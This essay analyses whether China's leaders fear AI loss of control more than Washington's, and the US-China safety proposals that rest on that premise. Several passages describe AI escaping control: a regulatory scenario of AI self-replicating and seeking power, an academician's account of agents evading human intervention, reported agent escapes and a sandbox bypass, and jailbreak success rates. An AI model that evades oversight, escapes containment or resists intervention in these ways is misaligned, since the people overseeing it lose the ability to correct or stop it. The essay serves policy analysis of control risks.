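# Policy proposals built on the premise that Beijing worries more about AI loss of control than Washington

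## What is claimed about Beijing's concern, and what is inferred from it

Analysts in the United States and China, the two leading developers of advanced AI, have argued for several years about whether their governments could agree to limit it. Some of these analysts believe that China's leaders worry more than America's about advanced AI escaping human control, and they base policy proposals on that claim. They variously propose that American experts talk to Chinese experts about shared dangers, that the two governments jointly ban certain AI behaviours, that they sign a treaty, or that Washington demand concessions from Beijing in return for a deal that Beijing wants more. The claim varies from one analyst to another, and the proposals depend on it to very different degrees.

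### Three things called "AI safety"

*Loss of control* is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an advanced AI system. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), written by three American policy researchers after a trip to China, defines it in nearly the same way. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveys the definitions in use, which differ beyond that core. Some writers reserve the term for cases with no clear way to regain control, and some have in mind only *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The paper proposes three degrees instead. "Deviation" causes harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be stopped only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

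A government can worry about the low end of that scale without worrying about the high end. The Straits Times (2026) reports Chinese examples of both in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, while a 2024 safety framework does not rule out AI that seeks power and competes with humans for control.

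Misuse differs from loss of control. A criminal who has a model write malware has not lost control of it, because the model is doing what its user wants. Political control of content is a separate concern, which in China means keeping chatbots from producing text that the Communist Party forbids. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Wang (2026) pointed to tests that found systematic limits in major Chinese models on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. Wang argued that ideological control and regime security are core to what Beijing means by AI safety.

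The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes different concerns about AI easy to confuse, as Sheehan (2024) explained in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He wrote that senior Party leaders had for years called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and that the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. Treating every official use of "AI safety" as a sign of fear about losing control of AI would therefore overstate that fear, perhaps badly. It can also be understated, since some official uses do appear to concern other safety risks. The Party leadership's July 2024 call for AI safety oversight appeared among provisions on disasters and biosecurity, and Sheehan was confident that it was not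 about chatbot content.

### Worrying more and worrying enough

The premise is that Beijing worries more about AI loss of control than Washington does. "Beijing" and "Washington" here mean the people who set national policy. What Chinese scientists or American company executives fear is relevant only to the extent that they influence those people.

The claim that Beijing worries more than Washington about AI loss of control is comparative. It is easily confused with a claim of *sufficient concern*, which means that one side worries enough to accept a given measure, whatever the other side feels. As an invented example, suppose worry is rated from 0 to 10 and there are two possible measures. Under the mild one, each government warns the other within a day if an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory. Under the drastic one, both stop training more capable models. Suppose either government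 would accept the mild measure once its worry reached 3, and the drastic one once it reached 9.

If Beijing's level of concern is 5 and Washington's is 2, the premise is true, but Beijing would still refuse the halt and Washington would refuse even the warning rule. If Beijing's is 4 and Washington's is 7, the premise is false, but both governments would sign the warning rule. Government *i* accepts measure *m* when its concern *c*ᵢ is at least its threshold *t*ᵢ(*m*), and a deal requires both governments to accept. The premise is only that *c* is larger for Beijing than for Washington, which doesn't establish whether either government's concern reaches its threshold.

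Beijing and Washington also differ in how much concern it would take for them to agree to a halt. A halt that freezes the current ranking looks worse to the runner-up than to the leader. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing could therefore worry more than Washington and still be harder to persuade.

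The claim that Beijing worries more than Washington matters little for a measure that both sides would adopt out of self-interest, except that it answers the American objection that China will race ahead whatever anyone does. It matters a great deal for *leverage*, the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose more without a deal. Leverage requires a difference between the two sides, and evidence that both governments are very worried does not establish one.

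### Where the premise came from

The premise reverses an older view, in which scientists and some officials in the West worried about catastrophe while Chinese developers pressed on regardless. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The older view rested partly on ignorance. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the Western concern about extreme risks.

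Elon Musk offered an early argument for the reverse. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2023 that Musk, after visiting China in May, said he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Communist Party's power, and that he thought the point had "resonated". Max Tegmark, a scientist who campaigns on AI risk, retold the story in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). In his version, some officials had never considered the possibility, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month. He was referring to rules on generative AI, which were not China's first. Sheehan dates the first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, to the year after September 2021, well before Musk's visit.

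Only the motive in the anecdote holds up. Tegmark told CNBC that the Chinese government would have reason not to build human-level AI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control. This is a serious argument, and it explains why the premise appeals to people who would never call the Party benevolent. But a government so attached to control may also be confident that it has it. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

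In May 2024 Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, appeared on Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast whose makers introduced it by claiming that AI safety was much more advanced in China than people generally appreciated. That August The Economist published *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024), "doomer" being slang for someone who thinks that unchecked AI could destroy humanity. The magazine described a group of elite scientists whom the Party listens to, most prominently the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, pushing back against officials who wanted to move fast. It judged that President Xi Jinping had just sent his clearest signal yet that he took the doomers seriously. Still, the headline was a question, and the article portrayed a divided elite. It compared China with other countries only conditionally, saying that if China went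 on to restrict the most advanced research, it would have gone further than any other big country.

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse (2025) argued against a view he found throughout American policy and technology circles, that the US needn't care about AI safety because China doesn't. He cited a Politburo study session on AI, an emergency plan that put AI safety alongside pandemics, pre-release safety assessments, and the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market. These examples show that Beijing regulates AI, but they are weaker evidence that it fears loss of control, since assessments and product removals can just as well serve political control of content.

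Washington's position had also shifted by May 2025, when Vice-President JD Vance said that if America paused over AI safety it might find itself "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (quoted in The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*). Fairly modest Chinese statements looked like alarm compared with such talk. That December, Kulacki (2025) wrote in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that Chinese officials appeared more concerned than US politicians, but he was writing about AI's disruptive social, cultural and political effects. Citing his comparison in support of the premise means substituting loss of control for those effects.

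### The four steps from worry to policy

Even deep worry does not produce policy by itself. Four steps lie between the feeling and a limit that holds:

1. Leaders believe the risk is real.
2. They rank it above falling behind.
3. They accept limits on their own developers.
4. They keep to those limits.

China's leaders may express concern about AI risk without believing in it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, an international statement on the risks of frontier AI, but Sheehan pointed out that it placed no new requirements on anyone and that signing kept Beijing included in international discussions. Leaders may also believe in the risk but think it manageable because they could shut off a dangerous system.

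A leader can also believe that AI might escape control but fear American dominance more. The Economist reported in 2024 that most of China's security officials saw falling behind America as the bigger risk, and Sheehan found the leadership "just as, if not more, worried" about falling behind as about safety. Someone who thinks the danger begins at a level of capability that others will reach first also has little reason to slow down. Thorbecke recounted that Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American firms were debating, and suggested that Chinese model makers might need to speed up.

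Leaders who believe AI loss of control is a danger and give it high priority may still resist a particular limit because ministries disagree over it or because a rival proposed it. The Economist reported that a national AI law due in 2024 dropped off the Chinese government's agenda after regulators disagreed about safety and speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called for worldwide *pacing*, or deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Beijing rejected an American-led pacing plan while releasing its own updated AI risk framework, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

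Accepting a limit and keeping to it are separate problems. In a 2023 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan warned against the common argument that Chinese regulations hardly matter because Xi and the Party have unchecked power to disregard their own rules. He has a point about domestic rules, which companies have to follow. An international limit is harder to maintain, because each government may gain by cheating while the other complies. It therefore needs *verification*, the technical or legal means of checking that a party keeps an agreement. Fear of losing control of AI is no substitute, because a frightened government may persuade itself that its own secret project is the careful one.

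The uncertainty compounds with each step. If, for illustration, each of the four steps had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

Governments also limit AI for reasons other than fear of losing control of it. China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and those rules began as a way to stop AI from disrupting censorship. Strict rules on Chinese developers therefore do not prove that anyone in Beijing fears losing control of AI. An American president who believed every warning would face the same four steps between concern and limits, and would have to get past Congress and the companies.

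### False, or only out of date

A critic of the premise may mean that it was never true, or that it was true in 2025 but no longer is. If it was never true, its supporters misread the Chinese statements of 2024 and 2025 and should distrust similar statements now. If it is no longer true, they read the evidence correctly at the time, and the premise could become true again.

A comparison of Beijing's and Washington's concern can become outdated when either government changes its approach. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a pattern in which the Party uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. Strictness that depends on the Party's confidence is weak evidence of lasting fear. Washington has shifted too. Asia Times reported that the US government, after years of light regulation,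 restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on national security grounds. Kelly and colleagues noted press coverage of a standing effort inside the Trump administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems.

The premise could become false because Washington grows more concerned or because Beijing grows less concerned, and the two changes would affect the warning rule differently. On the scale used earlier, with Beijing at 5 and Washington at 2, a rise to 6 in Washington would make the rule possible, while a drop to 1 in Beijing would remove its only supporter. Writers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, saw encouraging signs in 2026 that the two countries were beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. If they are right, the premise has become weaker and cooperation has become easier.

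### The proposals and their vocabulary

A few more terms recur in the proposals. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Chinese developers favour such models, and no government can recall released copies, which complicates any promise to shut down a dangerous system. *Export controls* are US rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Beijing wants them lifted, so they come up whenever a bargain is discussed. *Track II dialogue* means talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Kelly and two colleagues made a trip close to this kind when they visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. Kelly had served twice on the staff of the US National Security Council, but the three went as private researchers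 and could not commit Washington to anything.

The least demanding proposals ask for technical exchanges between experts on how to test AI systems and make them safe. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), wanted engagement to improve the safety of systems in both countries and to let each side know what precautions the other takes. Other proposals call for official talks between the two governments on the pace of AI development, or for joint *red lines*, which are specific AI behaviours or uses that the parties agree must never occur. Another proposal is a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

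The last group of proposals treats Chinese worry as leverage, on the reasoning that if Beijing fears loss of control more than Washington does, Washington can ask for something in return for a deal. In a September 2026 column that Jewish World Review carried, Thorbecke wrote that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips" and wanted talks on AI safety kept separate from the rest of the economic contest between the two countries.

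## The evidence on Chinese and American concern at the end of 2026

Thorbecke's rule that existential risk should not become a bargaining chip is needed only if Beijing fears the risk, because otherwise the chip would be worthless. Nobody outside the leadership can measure that fear, so analysts rely on documents, speeches, articles that passed the censors, and officials' later actions. A text can be good evidence that somebody in Beijing believes in the danger without showing that anyone there would accept a limit, so each piece of evidence has to be matched to the claim it supports.

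### Belief that the risk is real

Chinese regulators have acknowledged in writing for more than two years that AI could escape human control. According to The Straits Times, the country's first explicit loss-of-control scenario appeared in the September 2024 safety framework overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The scenario describes a future system that gets hold of outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power.

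In September 2025 the CAC released a longer version, in which the AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it gathers resources and replicates. This change matters because a government that trusts its ability to shut an AI down is counting on having time to notice the problem, and a sudden leap would take that time away. The 2025 version also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website later described as a guard against threats to human survival. The leap scenario is familiar from Western writing on AI risk, but Chinese regulators published it a year before Amodei's call for pacing, so they cannot have been echoing the American alarm of 2026.

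Xi Jinping said that AI must always stay under human control when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua. He added that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it. This may be the strongest evidence of Chinese concern, since Xi's beliefs matter more than anyone else's and he used the Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*. But in the same speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and Xinhua added that nobody was putting shackles on AI development.

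*Shikong* can also refer to a wide range of problems. *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), a Guangming Daily article by two Zhejiang scholars, quotes Xi's question about how people should live with machines that have begun to think, then calls for action against the risk of AI loss of control. But the article is about the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, and its remedies include shared courses, teacher exchanges and help with building networks, which suggests that the scholars did not have a runaway superintelligence in mind.

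Other Party writers in 2026 presented AI as a tool with no will of its own. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the Party periodical Hongqi Wengao, Yang Jianlei treated panic about machines replacing humans as a misconception that could lead to strategic misjudgement. A People's Daily columnist wrote in *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026) that AI has no consciousness and that its risks depend on who uses it, how and for what. The columnist also warned that the horse, Xi's metaphor for AI, could turn wild without reins, so someone can regard AI as a tool and still think it might escape control.

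Qing Yuan's (青原) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, goes further than any of these. It claims that frontier models already show signs of breaking loose from human constraint. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. This warning follows a list of deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons, and the article introduces it as more alarming than all of them.

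According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Qiushi Online's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the sentence word for word eleven days later, so it does not look like an editing mistake. Caution is still warranted because some Chinese readers take the phrase in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", as jacquesthibs pointed out, and some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

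Prominent engineers in China also make the technical argument behind such a warning. Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界* (2026) reports a talk on 20 November in which Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued that an AI agent can be dangerous without being conscious. He said that an agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to evade or resist it. He put much of the blame on reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and so can make an agent pay less attention to the rules it should follow to get them. Many American safety researchers would say much the same. Fang does not set national policy, though, so his talk shows only that the argument is circulating near people who do.

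Wang's account of the Chinese debate affects how far this evidence can be relied on. Wang attributes the lack of open debate to "control, not consent". When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that big data surveillance would extend state power, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans, but Wang would not take that acceptance at face value.

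If dissent is risky, outsiders can infer very little about what Chinese people fear from the lack of a Chinese outcry about runaway AI, so that silence is weak evidence against the premise. A frightening sentence in *Qiushi* shows what the leadership is willing to see in print, but it is ambiguous evidence for the premise. It could reflect sincere belief, a bid for standing in global AI governance, or preparation for talks, since it appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

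The first step therefore seems fairly well supported for China's regulators, and probably for Xi, at least in the sense that he thinks loss of control is possible. None of the texts shows how likely he thinks it is or how soon he expects it.

American concern grew a great deal in 2026, though much of the growth was outside the government. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) recounts that in June and July, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said publicly that safety might require deliberately slowing development. The employees' letter is striking because its signatories see the systems up close and stand to lose money from a slowdown, but it counts towards Washington's concern only if it influenced officials.

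Concern about AI had not visibly moved President Trump by September 2026. On 13 September he likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that will not happen, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that drew on Reuters. He sounded different ten weeks later. The day after meeting Xi in November, he said that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails" for AI and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", according to jacquesthibs.

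Trump may have had real second thoughts, or he may have been promoting a summit. The monitoring effort inside his administration, which Kelly and colleagues noted, suggests that at least some officials take runaway systems seriously, whatever the president says. Still, the premise is most plausible here, because Beijing's written record is longer and steadier than Trump's remarks. But a written record measures willingness to acknowledge a risk, and a leader can be more frightened than he admits.

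### Where the risk ranks beside falling behind

On the same day that Trump dismissed AI's critics, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in the CAC's own journal. It is the best single piece of evidence against the premise. Jinrongjie's (金融界) *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a financial news site, gives his six risks in order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and fake accounts to spread rumours and threaten political security.
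2. AI makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more automatic.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users leak them.
4. Certain countries monopolise the technology and hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear liability strain social governance.
6. AI transforms warfare.

Chen's list includes neither loss of control nor extinction, as Thorbecke pointed out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Even when Chen discussed AI agents, he worried that human outsiders could take over a popular open-source tool's permissions on a user's device. In the second item he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though Martin noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that he did not accuse anyone of using them against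 China.

Chen's fourth item, American technology controls and the imbalance they produce, deserves more attention than it has had. He counted being held back among the dangers of AI, but not AI escaping human control. He also wrote that innovation must be the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel 2026) describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control, which fits Chen's ordering well.

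Defenders of the premise can reasonably reply that Chen runs the ministry responsible for intelligence and the secret police, and that ministers tend to list the dangers their own ministries handle. The regulator whose journal printed the essay had also described AI competing with humans for power. Chen was concerned about AI too. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) led with his call for a comprehensive system to prevent and control its risks. These points weaken the omission as evidence against the premise, but it still counts, because if the leadership had decided that AI might end human rule, its security minister would surely have included that among his six risks.

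Beijing may also have thought little about the machines that might cause loss of control, rather than ranking the risk low. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said in May 2026 that Beijing is less focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese companies' pursuit of other lines of progress to a mixture of industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. Thompson (2026) recalled in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts had long insisted China's government and laboratories were not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

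That view was becoming outdated by the end of the year, at least for the companies. Chinese lab leaders now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. jacquesthibs reported that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea very plain. His impression was that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If he is right, they think AI is worth racing to build but don't expect it to become powerful enough to fear.

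Loss of control also competes with other Chinese worries about AI. Sheehan found in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI displacing workers had risen sharply over two years and had apparently reached high-level Party officials. The Party also worries about the political effect of this public anxiety. Unlike a takeover by machines, unemployment is familiar to any government and can be measured, which helps it compete for leaders' attention.

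In November 2026, Sheehan and Zhuang examined whether Chinese experts would nonetheless support a slowdown. They looked beyond the official replies to Amodei's September essay to the wider technology press and policy community, and found scepticism, much of it about Amodei's motives and some about whether a slowdown was feasible. Their view was milder than that of some others, who had argued from the scornful official replies that China had rejected safety cooperation outright.

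Even the official attacks focused on how Amodei and others talk about China and only lightly touched on pacing. Sheehan and Zhuang thought this was predictable, arguing that the Party will always respond to an attack on itself before it responds to the technology proposal that comes with it. They also reported that some influential members of China's AI policy community had expressed, in conversation, growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response.

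Scepticism about a slowdown leaves more room for persuasion than outright rejection. Somebody who doubts Amodei's motives might listen to a different messenger, or to a proposal that did not come with tighter export controls. Somebody who doubts that a slowdown is feasible might change their mind if verification improved. None of these changes would sway someone who rejects any slowdown because they believe China must catch up. But the most hopeful part of the study rests on private conversations, and its subjects advise on policy without deciding it. Sheehan and Zhuang stressed that the wider community was "in no way embracing pacing".

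Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relayed a South China Morning Post report. Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without impeding progress. He is one of many advisers, but his seat on a national committee makes his view at least as relevant as those of the unnamed people who confided in Sheehan and Zhuang.

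Even the *Qiushi* article treats the danger as less urgent than its wording suggests. Qing Yuan raised the prospect of a threat to human survival, but proposed that countries begin cooperating in low-sensitivity fields such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. The article also calls for giving industry room to experiment and does not call for a slowdown. Starting with easy subjects is defensible, since the writer's stated aim was to build trust between rival blocs, but someone who thought the emergency was near would be unlikely to propose this agenda.

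American leaders stressed the need to keep the country's lead in AI. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, Chen Qingrui reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Johnson's and Bessent's remarks appear in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, another Global Times article that drew on Reuters.

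Thompson said he often hears the argument in America that the country must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Gao could make the same argument with the countries' names swapped. Neither government has taken the second step, and at this point the claimed difference between them mostly disappears.

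Beijing's ranking could still shift, because the Party tends to reassert control when it feels technologically strong. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace this cycle back to 2017. Confidence rose in 2026. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, pointed with some pride to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came fourth of 189 in one set of evaluations, and judged that the gap with America was narrowing. If the cycle continues, Beijing should be more willing to tighten its rules, but that is no reason to expect the new rules to focus on loss of control.

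### Limits on their own developers

Documents that sound alike can differ enormously in what they require. The Chinese texts of 2024 to 2026 ask for the following.

| Text | Kind of text | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety frameworks, September 2024 and September 2025 | Guidance that the CAC oversaw | Nothing directly; they give regulators and standards bodies principles to work from |
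| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Joint policy guidelines from the CAC and other bodies | Developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour; users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Political address | Nothing for companies; it directs officials towards laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
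| Chen's essay, September 2026 | Signed article by a minister | Nothing; it calls for a system to prevent and control AI risks |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | Article in a Party journal | Nothing; it recommends red lines and human control in general terms |

Only the agent guidelines are specific about what developers should do. The Straits Times describes them as requirements, but their legal rank is modest. The People's Daily columnist, in his review of China's AI rules, listed them separately from laws and ministerial regulations, among documents that give industry a predictable policy environment. A Chinese company would still be unwise to ignore its regulator's guidelines, but a ministry that regarded runaway agents as urgent could have chosen a stronger legal instrument.

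The requirements are also modest. Being able to interrupt an agent is as useful when a shopping assistant places the wrong order as when a system tries to evade its operators, so a regulator could sensibly require it without fearing catastrophe. None of the five texts restricts how capable a model a company may train. Beijing has shown that it will accept fairly mild measures for its own companies, but not whether it would accept drastic ones.

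Fang's proposals show what a stricter rule might look like. He would let an AI system plan its own work but not rewrite its ultimate goals, and improve itself but not approve its own upgrades. It could use resources and call on tools, but could not start a self-sustaining loop of expansion or widen its own permissions. As Guangming Online reported them, these are an academician's principles and are not binding. The ban on self-approved upgrades would be a real constraint on any company that wanted a fully self-training model, so it would be a good test of how serious Beijing is.

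China's existing standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments and envisage outside researchers testing and auditing open models, but China has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic advocates. A Chinese Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that work on broader AI legislation was speeding up, The Straits Times reported. A national AI law has already dropped off the agenda once, so a draft would be better evidence than a promise to study one.

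Washington has written much less about loss of control, but the Trump administration issued an executive order on AI in June 2026 and restricted releases, including that of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Stopping or delaying a named frontier model is a stricter limit on a developer than anything in the table. However, Asia Times attributed the Mythos 5 restriction to national security, so it may reflect fear of what an enemy would do with the model rather than fear of losing control of it.

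Chinese observers noticed the change. Zhou wrote that Washington was abandoning its long-standing laissez-faire approach and tightening state control over AI, and cited Bessent's discussions with leading companies about placing roughly 5 percent of their shares in a government-designated vehicle. Zhou also saw a contradiction between the Pentagon's listing of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" and the American military's reported use of generative AI to select targets in Iran. A government that wants shares in AI companies and AI for its targeting is seeking control over the technology for itself, which is different from worrying that nobody will be able to control it.

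Both governments have therefore taken the third step in a limited way and mostly for other reasons. This fits poorly with the premise that Beijing worries more, because Washington has the shorter record of stated worry but imposed the tougher restriction. It is less of a problem for proposals that need only sufficient concern, since a state that has set up the means to hold back a model for one reason can use them for another.

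### Keeping to limits

The evidence is thinnest on the fourth step. Neither government has accepted an international limit on frontier development, so neither has a record of complying with one.

Wang contrasts the United States, where courts, journalists, researchers and campaign groups all take part in arguments over AI, with China, where no independent set of organisations can openly challenge the state and the big technology companies together. This difference could affect how breaches come to light. An American laboratory that secretly broke a limit would have to worry about reporters, lawsuits and its own staff. More than 1,000 employees across the industry have already signed a letter about slowing down. A Chinese laboratory would mostly have to worry about the Party, which may be enough if the Party wants to enforce the limit. But if the Party itself chose to cheat, foreigners would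 have few people in China to tell them.

A government could also promise in good faith to keep its AI systems contained and still fail. In July 2026 escaped OpenAI agents intruded into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reported. Fear of losing control makes a government want to keep such a promise but doesn't give it the technical means to do so.

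Bessent said the two leaders had agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Both sides may be sincere, but without an agreed text neither could later show that the other had broken the agreement.

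## Technical exchanges on AI risk between American and Chinese experts

Under the most modest proposal, American and Chinese experts would tell each other how they test AI models for dangerous abilities and how they keep the models under control. Each country would decide for itself how to use the information. Neither would promise to slow AI development, lift restrictions or accept limits in return, so the proposal avoids the problem of enforcement.

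Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Writing in July, two months after Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, he thought binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now". He expects each government to make the most important decisions domestically, because it considers them essential to its own security. He argues that talks would still help, because safer systems in both countries lower the risk of a disaster that crosses borders, and because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume the worst, which makes the race more dangerous.

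He doesn't ask Americans to believe what Chinese officials tell them. An official who claims to take a risk "very seriously" may be bluffing, but a long technical conversation often shows whether anyone on the other side has thought hard about the risk and built tests for it. This would be better evidence of Chinese concern than an article in a Party journal, though only the participants would have it.

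Former US officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities as well as safety. That is a good argument to put to American sceptics, but it gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

### What the experts would discuss

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) took up Sheehan's approach and proposed an agenda for it in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The agenda initially covers three risks: models that help people carry out cyberattacks, models that make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and unreliable models whose false statements, defective code or bad recommendations could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Specialists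 from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they check for these dangers before a model's release and how they reduce them.

That list does not explicitly mention loss of control, but some of the remedies address it, including alignment (getting models to do what their users intend) and techniques for keeping models inside safe environments. A government could therefore participate fully in the Brookings version without believing that AI might escape human control. Sheehan is more direct, and wants the two sides to share ways of testing whether a model can deliberately evade a human operator and whether it can discover new pathogens.

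MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to the strongest American models out of the talks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo called such access "politically radioactive" in the United States, and Anthropic's chief executive had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint work on making open-weight models more secure, but would not let Washington use the talks to press China to restrict them. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its developers, and Washington doesn't restrict American open models either.

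*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries share how they look for a danger but not what they find. One example is laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds. Researchers with different levels of expertise work in a secure facility, some of the time with a model's help, and the study compares their speed and accuracy with what they could manage from published literature alone. The two countries could discuss how to run such a study safely and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones, but they would not disclose how the researchers got the model to help. They could also compare how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the tactics that worked.

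Knight and Singer apply similar caution to safeguards. Content filters and usage restrictions sit outside the model, so experts can discuss them without revealing how anyone built it. Methods that require access to a model's inner workings would stay off limits. This protects trade secrets but limits what the exchanges can contribute on loss of control. A filter can block a terrorist's request for a pathogen, but it is less useful against a system that has acquired aims of its own, where researchers would want to look inside the model or change how developers train it. The exchanges that are easiest to defend in Washington may therefore do the least to address loss of control.

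The United States has a clear interest in safer Chinese models. Knight and Singer cite US government research that found DeepSeek's R1-0528 model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Standard jailbreaking methods produced harmful responses 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American systems. However, R1-0528 was old by the end of 2026, and these tests measured misuse rather than loss of control.

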